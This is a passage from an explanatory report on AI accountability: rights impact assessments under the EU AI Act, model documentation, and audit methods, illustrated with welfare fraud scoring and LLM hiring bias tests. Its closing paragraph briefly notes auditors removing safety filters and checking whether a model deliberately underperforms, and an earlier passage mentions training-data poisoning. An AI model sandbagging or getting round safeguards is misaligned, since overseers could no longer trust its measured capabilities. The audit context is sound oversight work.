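The legal scholar Mantelero (2026) sets out one method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note for EU-funded researchers. The European Commission published the note as ethics advice, not official guidance on the Act. The method has four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right, according to Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. It does not use numerical scores or average across rights. Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free desktop program that takes a similar approach and rates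 four indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026) in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

For a fraud score, an assessor might start with the right to respect for private life and the home.

- **Gravity.** A request for a missing bank statement is a nuisance. An unannounced visit, in which an official looks through someone's home for signs of an undeclared partner, is a serious intrusion.
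- **Likelihood.** On past applications, Amsterdam's original model wrongly flagged more than one in six non-Dutch applicants. The chance that a flag leads to a visit is a separate figure, which the city would have to take from its investigators' records.
- **Number of people.** The model scores every applicant, but an investigation also affects partners and children who never applied for anything.
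- **Reversibility.** The city can close a file and pay arrears. It cannot undo a visit, and back payment does not restore a home that a family has already lost.

Much of this practice derives from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which treat the number of people affected and the difficulty of repairing the harm as parts of severity. Some methods count the number of people towards likelihood instead. A harm that ruins a few lives can then be rated in the middle of the scale, even though it is certain to happen to someone, because the small number of victims lowers its likelihood rating. Assessors can avoid this by recording the number separately.

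### Why a grave violation should not be averaged away

Suppose false flags stop people's payments, so the fraud score gets the worst rating, four, for the right to social assistance, and a one for each of five other rights. The average is 1.5, which looks harmless. If the city adds five more rights that the system barely affects, also rated one, the average falls to about 1.3, although no claimant is better off.

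A related flaw in multiplying likelihood by severity is that the ranking of harms depends on how the levels are numbered. With levels numbered one to four, a near-certain nuisance (4 × 1) ties with an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 4). If the severity levels are numbered 1, 2, 5 and 10 instead, the catastrophe scores 10 and the nuisance still scores 4. Neither numbering is more correct, because words such as "low" and "high" give the order of the levels but not the distance between them.

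There is also a legal reason. A public authority may limit most Charter rights, but each limit must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate. The European Union applied this reasoning to its ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The legislators acknowledged that the ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, stated whom it protects, and explained how they had kept it narrow. They weighed the competing interests openly and justified each restriction.

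Rating each right separately would have made Amsterdam's position clearer. Reweighting the training data was a reason to change the rating for discrimination, but it was irrelevant to the home visits and to the claimants' objection that scoring everyone was disproportionate.

That objection has no obvious place in Article 27 either. None of the six elements requires the deployer to show that the system is necessary, or that a less intrusive method would not work as well.

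Assessments without a total score are harder to check and compare. Anyone can recalculate a Canadian score, and a ministry with 50 systems can rank them by it. Without a total, two careful assessors may disagree about whether a home visit is a "high" or a "very high" intrusion, and no formula will settle the matter. An outsider can still challenge the reason given for a rating, but only if they have access to the document and the reason is specific enough.

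### The overlap with data protection

EU law already requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A fraud score would normally need one. The original Article 27 required the rights assessment to "complement" the data protection assessment wherever the latter already met one of the article's duties. The amended text lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in.

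EDRi accepts this where the older document covers the same issue, but worries that deployers will declare everything covered and skip the rest. It argues that most organisations concentrate on data security in their data protection assessments, and that some harms come from automation itself or from how an office uses the output, rather than from personal data. For a fraud score, the data protection assessment would cover the 15 data points and who may see them, but it might leave out what happens to a family whose payment arrives six weeks late.

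The cross-reference could also help, though EDRi does not make this point. EU data protection law requires organisations to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, but Article 27 does not. A city that had done this assessment well would improve its rights assessment by including it. Much depends on how organisations complete the data protection assessment, and its format is also changing. Liebermann (2026), in *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, reports that the European Data Protection Board proposed a standard template in April 2026.

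The official template for the rights assessment is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced it on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The Commission's AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the questions follow the six elements. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment and when. Deployers will have to use the final version of the template, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool.

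The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), called for meaningful public consultation during the template's development and for guidance on carrying out the assessments. The Commission is now consulting on a finished draft. It has also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the form on one of their own systems. If too many volunteer, it will choose a balance of sectors, sizes and countries. Volunteers are likely to be better prepared than the average local authority, so a smooth trial would be weak evidence of how well the form works for the organisations that will find it hardest.

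### From a form to a decision

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) aims to prevent deployers from filling in an assessment form after they have already decided to go ahead. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote it with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, mainly for public authorities. The guide divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire, to which the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and the researcher Michele Loi contributed extensively. ECNL calls the temptation to turn the assessment into a checklist "inherently dangerous". It describes a good assessment as a structured discussion of adverse impacts, and insists that the results inform the decision to deploy.

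For a fraud score, that would mean starting before the city has signed a contract or trained a model, while the project is still easy to cancel. The city could write down in advance which findings would end the project and who has the authority to end it. Amsterdam did part of this when it chose a fairness test, but after the model failed, the city adjusted it and carried on. With stopping rules set in advance, the city would have had to discuss earlier how many repairs to attempt and what to do about an objection that no repair could meet.

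Under Article 27, authorities can go further than the six elements. They can add a test of necessity, publish the whole assessment, or decide not to use the system.

### Hearing the people affected

Article 27 does not require anyone to talk to claimants. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the assessment, cites Recital 96 of the Act, where the legislators suggest involving stakeholders. Recitals help interpret a law but do not create duties.

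Recruitment can start from the list of affected groups under element (c). An open invitation tends to attract people with time, confidence and fluent Dutch. To reach others, a city can work through advice centres, tenants' groups and legal aid lawyers, and write to a random sample of recipients. It should look especially for people who gave up claiming and people it has wrongly investigated, since the latter know what an investigation involves. Anyone who depends on the city for their income has reason to be careful about criticising it, so someone outside the benefits office should do the interviews and keep participants' names from caseworkers. Payment, interpreters and childcare also affect who comes.

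The Ada Lovelace Institute designed such a process in 2022 for a planned database of medical images in England's health service. Companies that wanted the data would first list the effects they expected. They would then discuss these with a paid panel of patients and members of the public, and revise their assessment before a committee decided on access. This order gives the panel something specific to criticise, and the committee can see what each applicant changed in response.

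Assessors can show participants the letter a flagged person would receive and ask what they would do next, whom they would call, and what would happen at home in the meantime. This is more useful than explaining machine learning, which participants do not need to understand.

Their answers can change a finding. Suppose the city's draft rates a wrongful check as a minor harm because the claimant only has to send documents before the city closes the file. In an interview, a woman says that the city paused her payments during a check, so she missed her rent and her landlord began eviction proceedings. The severity rating should now go up, and the reversibility rating should get worse. The assessment also needs an entry on housing, which the draft lacked. The city could also consider a new remedy, such as continuing to pay people until an investigation has found something.

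One account cannot show how common the problem is. To find out, the city would have to search its records for paused payments and compare them with rent arrears. If such cases were rare, the likelihood rating would stay low, but the harm would still be grave for the people affected. The Canadian visa applicants' comments were useful in a similar way because they pointed to an omitted harm, the burden of waiting, without establishing its cause.

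Participation works less well when people reject the whole project, as Amsterdam's claimants did. If officials can only offer adjustments, the consultation has started too late. Officials should at least reply to each objection in writing, saying what they changed or why they changed nothing, so that the council and the public can judge the answer.

### An international standard and the US federal rules

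Organisations outside the EU, or outside the scope of Article 27, can use ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025. It gives guidance on when in an AI system's life to assess its effects on individuals, groups and society, how to do so, and what to record. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can follow it. Auditors cannot certify an organisation against it because it contains guidance, not requirements. They can do so under ISO/IEC 42001, a companion standard for managing AI that requires impact assessments.

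In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using one, an agency must assess its purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help build the system must review it, and an official must accept the risk in writing. Agencies had a year to comply. Unlike Article 27, the memorandum requires agencies to stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

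### Evidence from a classroom and a company

There is little research on whether open-ended assessments make people think differently, and less on whether they change systems. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari studied 38 students taking a university course on AI ethics. The students played roles such as product manager or machine-learning scientist. In teams, they completed one of three existing templates for an imaginary generative AI system, and filled in questionnaires before and after.

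Their answers gave preliminary evidence that an impact assessment can influence how people perceive a system's risks. The researchers did not run significance tests, and 38 people across three templates are too few to rank the templates. Because every team used a template, the researchers could not separate its effect from the effect of discussing the system with classmates. The students had also chosen a course on ethics and had no product to launch.

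The wording of a template may still matter, because people may overlook harms that it leaves out. If the EU made a single template compulsory, every deployer required to use it would work from a form with the same omissions. In its trial, the Commission could look for these omissions by giving the same system to several teams and asking some of them to list the possible harms before they see the form.

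Companies run such assessments too. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) examines a programme at an audio-streaming company. Such a programme could make assessment routine without changing the company's products. A company that assesses its own recommendations also works under different conditions from a welfare office, where the people affected cannot switch to another provider.

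Neither study tracked an assessment's effects on people. For a fraud score, a useful study would record the planned design before the assessment, the changes that followed, and the number of wrongful investigations after launch. It could compare cities that adopt the assessment at different times. The staggered deadlines of 2027 and 2030 may make such a comparison possible, because some public authorities will have to assess their new systems while others are still running old ones without an assessment.

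## Documentation requirements and whether the records can be checked

A city that writes a rights assessment of a fraud score has to take many of its facts from the company that built the software. If the company writes only that it "tested for bias", the city can copy the claim into its assessment, but nobody can check it. Documentation is useful to outsiders if it is detailed enough for them to repeat a test or find a contradiction.

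### What a checkable record contains

An outsider first needs to know the system's intended use and version. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that developers should list out-of-scope uses that are easy to confuse with the intended one. Amsterdam built Smart Check to screen new applications, whereas Rotterdam ranked people who already received benefits, so Amsterdam's record should have listed such ranking as out of scope. The version record should include the threshold as well as the model, because moving the 0.56 cut-off changes who gets investigated even if the model stays the same.

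A description of the data should explain where the cases came from, who labelled them, and which the developers used for training and which for testing. A stored list of case numbers would have let Amsterdam reproduce its split between training and test cases. The test conditions include the sample, the measure, the settings, and who decided what the right answer was.

Results by group are necessary because an average can hide a large difference between groups. A model that wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 people has an overall rate of 10 percent, but the rate could be 8 percent in one group (72 of 900 people) and 28 percent in another (28 of 100).

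The record should list known failures so that users know what to avoid and outsiders know where to look first. A log of changes lets readers match each result to the version it belongs to. The record should also name a person or post responsible for answering questions and correcting mistakes.

With invented figures, a city could replace "tested for bias" with this entry:

> Version 2.3 was tested on 14 March 2026 with a threshold of 0.56. The sample was all 4,000 applications received from July to December 2025, none of them in the training data. Investigators checked every flagged case. The system wrongly flagged 15 percent of all non-citizen applicants (150 of 1,000) and 12 percent of all citizen applicants (360 of 3,000). The gap was 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.5 to 5.5. The version failed because the gap exceeded the 2-point limit set before the test.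 Differences by sex, age or parenthood were not tested. Version 2.3 has new training weights for nationality, which version 2.2 did not have. The responsible official is the head of data analysis in the income department.

The confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. With a quarter as many applicants and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −2 to 8 points, so the test could not rule out that the two groups fared equally.

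Anyone can check the arithmetic from the entry alone. Someone with access to version 2.3 and the sample can rerun the test. A reader without access can still compare the entry with other records, such as the city's annual statistics. If the statistics show 9,000 applications in those six months, the sample did not include all of them.

### Who writes the records, and for whom

Developers and public bodies use several kinds of record, and they differ most in who has to keep them current.

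| Record | Author | Main readers | Duty to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer of the model | People choosing a model or building on it | Usually none |
| Datasheet | Creator of the dataset | The dataset's creators and users | Usually none |
| System card | Company releasing the system | Customers, researchers, journalists | Usually none; a new model tends to get a new card |
| EU technical file | Provider of a high-risk system | Regulators | Provider must keep it current |
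| Public register | Organisation using the system, or a central office | The public | Depends on the register |

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document with nine sections. The card gives the model's developer, date, version, intended uses and test results. They wanted it to include results for combinations of groups, such as older women, as well as for each group separately. A model card describes only the model, so one for Smart Check could have been complete without mentioning home visits.

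Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in 2018, naming it after the sheets that come with electronic components. It describes why a dataset was created, what it contains, how the data were collected and who maintains it. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) notes that datasheets are meant for a dataset's creators as well as its users, since writing one makes the creators examine their own choices. A good datasheet for Rotterdam's training data would have disclosed that the "fraud" label included honest mistakes.

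A system card covers a model together with the safeguards around it. Companies decide what goes in, so the content can shrink from one release to the next. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated classifiers detected misuse and when the company warned, suspended or banned users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's card for the later model o3 had much less on enforcement.

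The EU AI Act's technical file is the most demanding of these records. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must document its purpose, version, design, data, human oversight, test methods and possible discriminatory effects. The file must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and changes made over the system's life. The provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. These rules apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The public has no general right to read the file, so its value depends on whether regulators ask for it.

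Public registers cover many systems in little detail. Under the AI Act, providers must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database and keep the entries up to date, and public authorities must register their use of these systems. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

A city that bought a fraud score would need several of these records to understand it, plus its own account of what investigators do with a flagged case.

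### Missing sections

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of model cards. It examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models there in October 2022, or about 43 percent, had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

The researchers searched each card for keywords using software and found a section on training in 74.3 percent of cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4 percent and one on evaluation in 15.4 percent. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39 percent had a limitations section and 47 percent an evaluation section. The evaluation sections tended to give a single result for the whole test set, which can hide errors in particular groups.

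Keyword searches can cover thousands of documents, but they may miss a limitation described in unexpected words, and they count a section as present even if it says almost nothing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) instead graded how fully 100 Hugging Face cards covered each topic. More than 90 percent included evaluation metrics, but only about 20 percent covered interpretability (how people can understand the model's outputs). The higher figure for evaluation does not show that cards have improved since 2022, because both the sample and the method differed.

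### Vague sections

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much detail developers gave on seven topics in the documents they published with 186 releases of general-purpose models. Each topic was scored from 0 to 3: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result without enough explanation, and 3 for a result with enough method and context to understand it. "Tested for bias" would get 1, and the invented entry above would probably get 3.

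| Topic | Releases with a score of 0, out of 186 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 171 | 92% |
| Privacy | 154 | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 | 67% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 109 | 59% |
| Financial costs | 100 | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 50% |

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the releases. For 20 of the releases, two people scored every topic independently. Their agreement was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is high enough to make large differences between topics credible.

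The researchers also coded 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. Outside evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, while developers' own reports averaged 0.77. Part of this gap arises because the researchers searched for outside work on each topic and so found sources that covered it, while release documents scored zero for every topic they left out. The comparison shows that detailed evaluation is possible, but it exaggerates how much more thorough outsiders are.

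Outsiders also cannot fill every gap. They can test a model's answers for stereotypes, but they need the developer's records to find out how much it paid its data labellers. None of the outside evaluations covered labour.

Ten interviews with people at companies and non-profits that develop models suggest why so much is missing. One interviewee said that developers often run evaluations only if they help product adoption, if they affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". Another said that companies reported nothing about the environment because it had become a touchy subject. In the documents, reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, which fits this account. Developers had reported it before, so difficulty alone does not explain the drop.

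### Results that nobody can repeat

Wan and colleagues come closest to measuring whether outsiders can check a record. Their index scores 13 companies that build general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, at 95, and Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, at 14 each.

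Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others need to repeat them. Four published tests of risks at release, and only IBM's were repeatable. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may answer from memory, so even an accurately reported score can overstate its ability.

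Even IBM's entries leave questions unanswered. The passage that the researchers quote lists seven risk scores, including 0.85 for discrimination, but gives no sample size or margin of error. The scores are for version 3.0 of IBM's Granite model, but the index assessed version 3.3, so a reader would need to know whether anyone had repeated the test on the newer version.

The average fell from 58 in the previous edition, in 2024, to 41, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and some became stricter. The list of companies also changed, and seven companies wrote their own reports, down from 14. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

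The AI Act may improve disclosure about training data, where most companies in the index scored poorly. It now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data they trained on. This duty is separate from the technical file for high-risk systems.

### Canada's register

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 organisations. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry with the framework Das had also used in the visa study. Das did the first round of coding, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often independent coders would agree, so their counts from the register's fixed fields are more reliable than their judgements about its language.

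The register has fields for a system's purpose, users, status, developer and data sources, but the researchers list none for known failures or test results by group. An official could therefore complete every field without giving an outsider anything to test. About 86 percent of the systems in the register were for government employees, and 24.4 percent of entries did not specify the data. Many entries described faster work or smaller backlogs without mentioning errors, and few explained how staff learned to interpret the outputs.

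The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry does not explain how officers review the flags, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically leads to a search.

The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process visa applications and one that lawyers and researchers have criticised. The department may have left it out or listed it under another name. Das and colleagues point out that people outside government cannot find it either way. A register could reduce this problem by including the names the public and press use.

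### Trade secrets, security and upkeep

Companies have real reasons to withhold some information. Google told Wan and colleagues that details of the computing power used in training, combined with a model's size, architecture and data, could help competitors copy its approach and attackers reverse-engineer the model. It also warned that details about training data could help people poison that data by planting material to corrupt a future model.

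The arguments against disclosure are stronger for some facts than for others. A competitor learns little about how to build a model from its error rates for men and women. IBM received every point for disclosing data, computing power and other resources, so full disclosure is possible, although IBM sells to businesses, which may reward disclosure more than consumers would. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google, described how they protect their models from theft, which suggests that companies can disclose even security measures at a suitable level of detail.

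Publishing a fraud score's exact inputs and threshold might help a dishonest applicant avoid a flag, but publishing the share of honest applicants it wrongly flags would not. Results for very small groups may need protection because they could identify individuals. Publishing test questions is also risky, since developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. A provider can withhold such material from the public and still give it to a regulator or auditor in confidence.

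Writing the documentation usually takes less work than running the tests it describes. According to Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee who wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models spent an average of 40 minutes writing each one, which did not include any new tests. Downloads rose moderately compared with similar models that got no new card, so documentation may also benefit developers, although the study tracked downloads for only three weeks afterwards.

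Keeping results current takes more work, because someone has to repeat the tests. For Smart Check, repeating them meant investigating flagged applicants again. Software can automatically record the version, date, threshold and data files each time a team changes a system. Automation already fills in sections that people neglect. On Hugging Face, model-building tools had apparently generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. People still have to distinguish changes that call for a new test, such as a new threshold or a new group of applicants, from those that don't, such as a corrected spelling mistake.

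### Why a complete record can be false

The completeness studies measure disclosure, so a high score does not mean that the disclosed information is true. A developer could invent a sample size and still get a full score. Reuel and colleagues say that they did not judge whether the evaluations were sound.

Most false records probably have ordinary causes. A team may test several samples and record only the most favourable result, copy figures from an earlier version, or describe the procedure it planned instead of the one it followed. An entry can also become false without anyone editing it, as happened when Amsterdam's result for the reweighted model no longer held in the live pilot.

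To catch these errors, a checker has to compare the record with evidence that its author did not create for the documentation, such as computer logs, the original case files or a fresh test. Adding more fields to the record will not catch them. Only a rerun exposed the discrepancies in Amsterdam's published bias report. A regulator with limited time could pick a few entries at random and ask the provider to reproduce them. Providers would then have a reason to make every entry accurate, because they would not know which ones would be checked.

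### Why a missing record does not prove a missing test

An organisation may have run a test but kept the result private, or published it where nobody looked. For six companies that did not write their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched public sources by hand and with an AI agent. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found information that the researchers had missed, and on eight it missed information that they had found. If they had used either search alone, they would have recorded some public information as missing.

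After the researchers sent all 13 companies their provisional results, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Some of the apparent gaps were therefore failures to find or publish information that the companies already had.

Code for a test also doesn't prove that the test was run. A reader who found the unused bias script in Rotterdam's code could have wrongly assumed that the city had run it.

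Developers almost never state that they did not run a test. Reuel and colleagues had a rule for scoring such statements but found none. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an unreported test was run. The same uncertainty arises when an employer posts no bias audit of its hiring software.

A regulator can still penalise a missing record where the law requires one, without proving that the test never took place. Forms could also remove much of the ambiguity by replacing blank fields with four possible answers: tested, with the result attached; tested, with a reason for withholding the result; not tested, with a reason; or not applicable, with a reason. Amsterdam would then have had to choose one of these for its face-comparison system, instead of leaving the impact assessment as "not filled in".

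## What auditors can see and what they can conclude from it

An auditor who doubts a written record can look for other evidence, but only as far as the auditee or the law allows. Reading a city's website, running test cases through its fraud-scoring system and interviewing its investigators can lead to three different conclusions about that system. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of leading AI companies rely on public information and on products anyone can use.

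### Public outputs and test accounts

An auditor with no special access can collect public material, such as search results, published decisions and the provider's own claims. This is enough to show that a system contradicts what its provider says about it. If a company says its chatbot never recommends drug doses, one public conversation in which it does so refutes the claim, but doesn't show how often the chatbot recommends them.

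An auditor using test accounts signs up as an ordinary user, chooses the inputs and records the outputs. This is called black-box access, because the auditor cannot see how the system produces its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. With it, the auditor can attribute the outputs to the system itself and test situations that have not yet come up in real use. The company keeps its code secret, and the same test still works after the company changes its methods.

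A failure in such a test proves that the system can fail, but a clean result only limits how often it is likely to fail. If 300 independent test questions produce no bad answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions). At that rate, a service that answers a million such questions a day would give about 10,000 bad answers daily. The limit applies only to questions and accounts like those in the test. Companies can vary filters, memory and the underlying model from user to user, so a new account may not get the same treatment as a customer of two years.

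Cen and Alur add that black-box tests cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, which may matter in court.

### A paired test of hiring models

Suppose an employer asks a language model to rate job applicants, and women get higher ratings than men. The women may be better qualified, or the model may favour them. A paired test, which researchers adapted from field experiments on employers, can distinguish between these explanations because the two applications in each pair differ in only one trait.

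In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on eight models. They used applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and a recorded video interview. First they gave GPT-3.5 the real applications and compared how often it would select each group. The result depended on the minimum rating that counted as selection. With a minimum of 5 out of 5, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, although these estimates were imprecise. With a minimum of 4, it selected White applicants more often, and with a minimum of 3, it selected the groups at nearly equal rates. None of these comparisons could separate bias from differences between the applicants.

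The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other direct clues. This produced 6,408 applications. To check that the clues worked, they asked the models to identify each fictional applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended identities more than 90 percent of the time. The models then rated the applications from 1 to 5.

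With invented ratings, the calculation goes like this:

1. For one applicant, the four versions with women's names get 4, 4, 5 and 4, an average of 4.25. The four with men's names all get 4. The difference is 0.25 points, and the applicant's qualifications cannot explain it because they are the same in all eight versions.
2. Averaged over all 801 applicants, the difference is 0.06 points in favour of women.
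3. The differences vary between applicants with a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is 0.40 ÷ √801, or 0.014, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.09 points. The calculation uses 801 and not 6,408 because eight versions of one application are not eight independent pieces of evidence.
4. If the ratings themselves have a standard deviation of 0.75, the estimate is 0.06 ÷ 0.75, or 0.08 standard deviations. This last step allows comparison between models that spread their ratings differently.

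In the real test, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The racial gaps were smaller for the two models from Mistral. On GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

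Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the presumption is that the model treats men and women alike, the invented result overturns it, because the interval excludes zero. If the law instead presumed a gap of at least 0.10 points until the employer proved otherwise, the same result would overturn that presumption too. An auditor could truthfully report either that the model favours women or that the gap is within the limit, so someone has to set the presumption and the limit before the test.

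Even a precise estimate of a score gap does not show how many applicants miss out on a job. A gap of 0.06 points could mean that six more women than men in every hundred get one extra point, which matters only if that point takes them over the employer's cut-off. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a process they had built themselves, and as far as they knew, the school district used no algorithm to evaluate applicants.

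A paired test on names can also miss bias based on other details. If software deletes names and pronouns before the model sees an application, changing them has no effect, but the model may still respond to clues such as a women's college or a sports club. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns had little effect on the gaps in selection rates among their real applicants. Other studies have found gaps in the opposite direction, so an employer needs to test its own system on its own applicants.

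### A crowd audit of AI agents

The eight models in that test are now several generations old, and researchers have extended the approach beyond hiring. In November, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models make everyday choices when they play people from different groups. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, increasingly make such choices.

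The researchers used a US government survey of how Americans spend their time to generate dilemmas, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. GPT-5.4 played 20 fictional people from each racial, gender or political group and chose between two actions. The researchers then measured the largest gap between groups in the share choosing an action. In one case, 25 percent of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while 100 percent of the characters in the other political groups did, a gap of 75 percentage points.

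The researchers found 506 cases with a statistically significant gap. They were searching for bias and could rewrite a dilemma up to three times if it showed no gap, so that number does not measure how common bias is. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each of four attempts, an unbiased pairing of activity and trait could have up to a 19 percent chance of ending up in the collection. Most of the cases are probably not due to chance, though, because when the researchers repeated 306 of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' relative order reappeared in 93 and 94 percent, respectively.

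This comparison is less controlled than the hiring test because the fictional people also had different backgrounds, personalities and preferences. A gap could therefore come from stereotypes in those descriptions as well as from how a model acts on them. Repeating the test with the same characters cannot separate the two causes.

The researchers then asked 500 US adults which cases most deserved a review. Participants saw two cases at a time and made 8,010 choices. Individual participants barely agreed, choosing the same case on repeated pairs 52.9 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. But a statistical model that ranks cases by how often they win such comparisons still identified 36 cases with clearly higher priority and 34 with clearly lower priority. Random choices would have produced about 17 such cases in total.

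Participants gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases in which every member of a group acted alike. The size of the gap mattered only for political groups. Some participants accepted a bias because it matched their own expectations. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it was realistic. Participants gave gender cases the lowest priority overall. A crowd can point an auditor to problems that experts overlook, but a low ranking from the crowd is not evidence that a case is harmless.

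### Data from users and platforms

Test accounts and fictional people have no real history. Users can fill this gap by installing a browser extension that records what they see, or by sending researchers a copy of their personal data, which EU law entitles them to request. Donated data can prove what a system did to particular people, but it is unreliable for estimating how often that happened, because people with a grievance are more likely to take part.

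Suppose a city wrongly investigates 500 of 10,000 welfare applicants, or 5 percent. If 50 of those 500 donate their letters, but 95 of the other 9,500 applicants do, 34 percent of the donors were wrongly investigated. An auditor who assumed the donors were typical of all applicants would overstate the rate almost sevenfold.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers who meet certain conditions request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform is established.

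To qualify for internal data, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must concern either "systemic risks" in the EU, such as effects on fundamental rights, elections or minors, or what platforms do to reduce those risks. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

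Cen and Alur point out that provisions like Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act let researchers audit for problems that regulators may not consider. With internal data, a researcher could measure how often a platform recommended self-harm videos to teenagers, without depending on volunteers. It would be harder to show how much the recommendations increased viewing of these videos, because some teenagers search for them themselves. The researcher also has to trust the platform to extract the data completely. Article 40 does not cover a city's fraud score or an employer's hiring software, since neither is a large online platform.

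### Decision logs

A decision log records each case that a system handled, including the inputs, the score, the system version and what staff did next. An auditor can use the log to count how often the system selected people from each group and how often staff overruled it. These counts describe the deployed system, whereas a paired test may describe only the model.

The log records outcomes only for cases that someone checked. If a city investigates only the applications its model flags, auditors cannot tell from the log how many cases of fraud the model missed. Investigating a random sample of unflagged applications would let them estimate that number, but it would also subject more honest people to an investigation.

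The auditee keeps the log, so it may be incomplete. An auditor can pick paper files at random and look for them in the log, then pick log entries and look for the files. Missing matches would show that the log is unreliable, although a small sample could miss a few omissions.

### Model internals

Auditors with "grey-box" access see some of a model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. With "white-box" access, they can examine the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. For a small model like Smart Check, an auditor can change each of the 15 inputs in turn and calculate exactly how the score changes. Large language models are harder to interpret, but auditors can remove the safety filters, retrain the model to test what it can do, or look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

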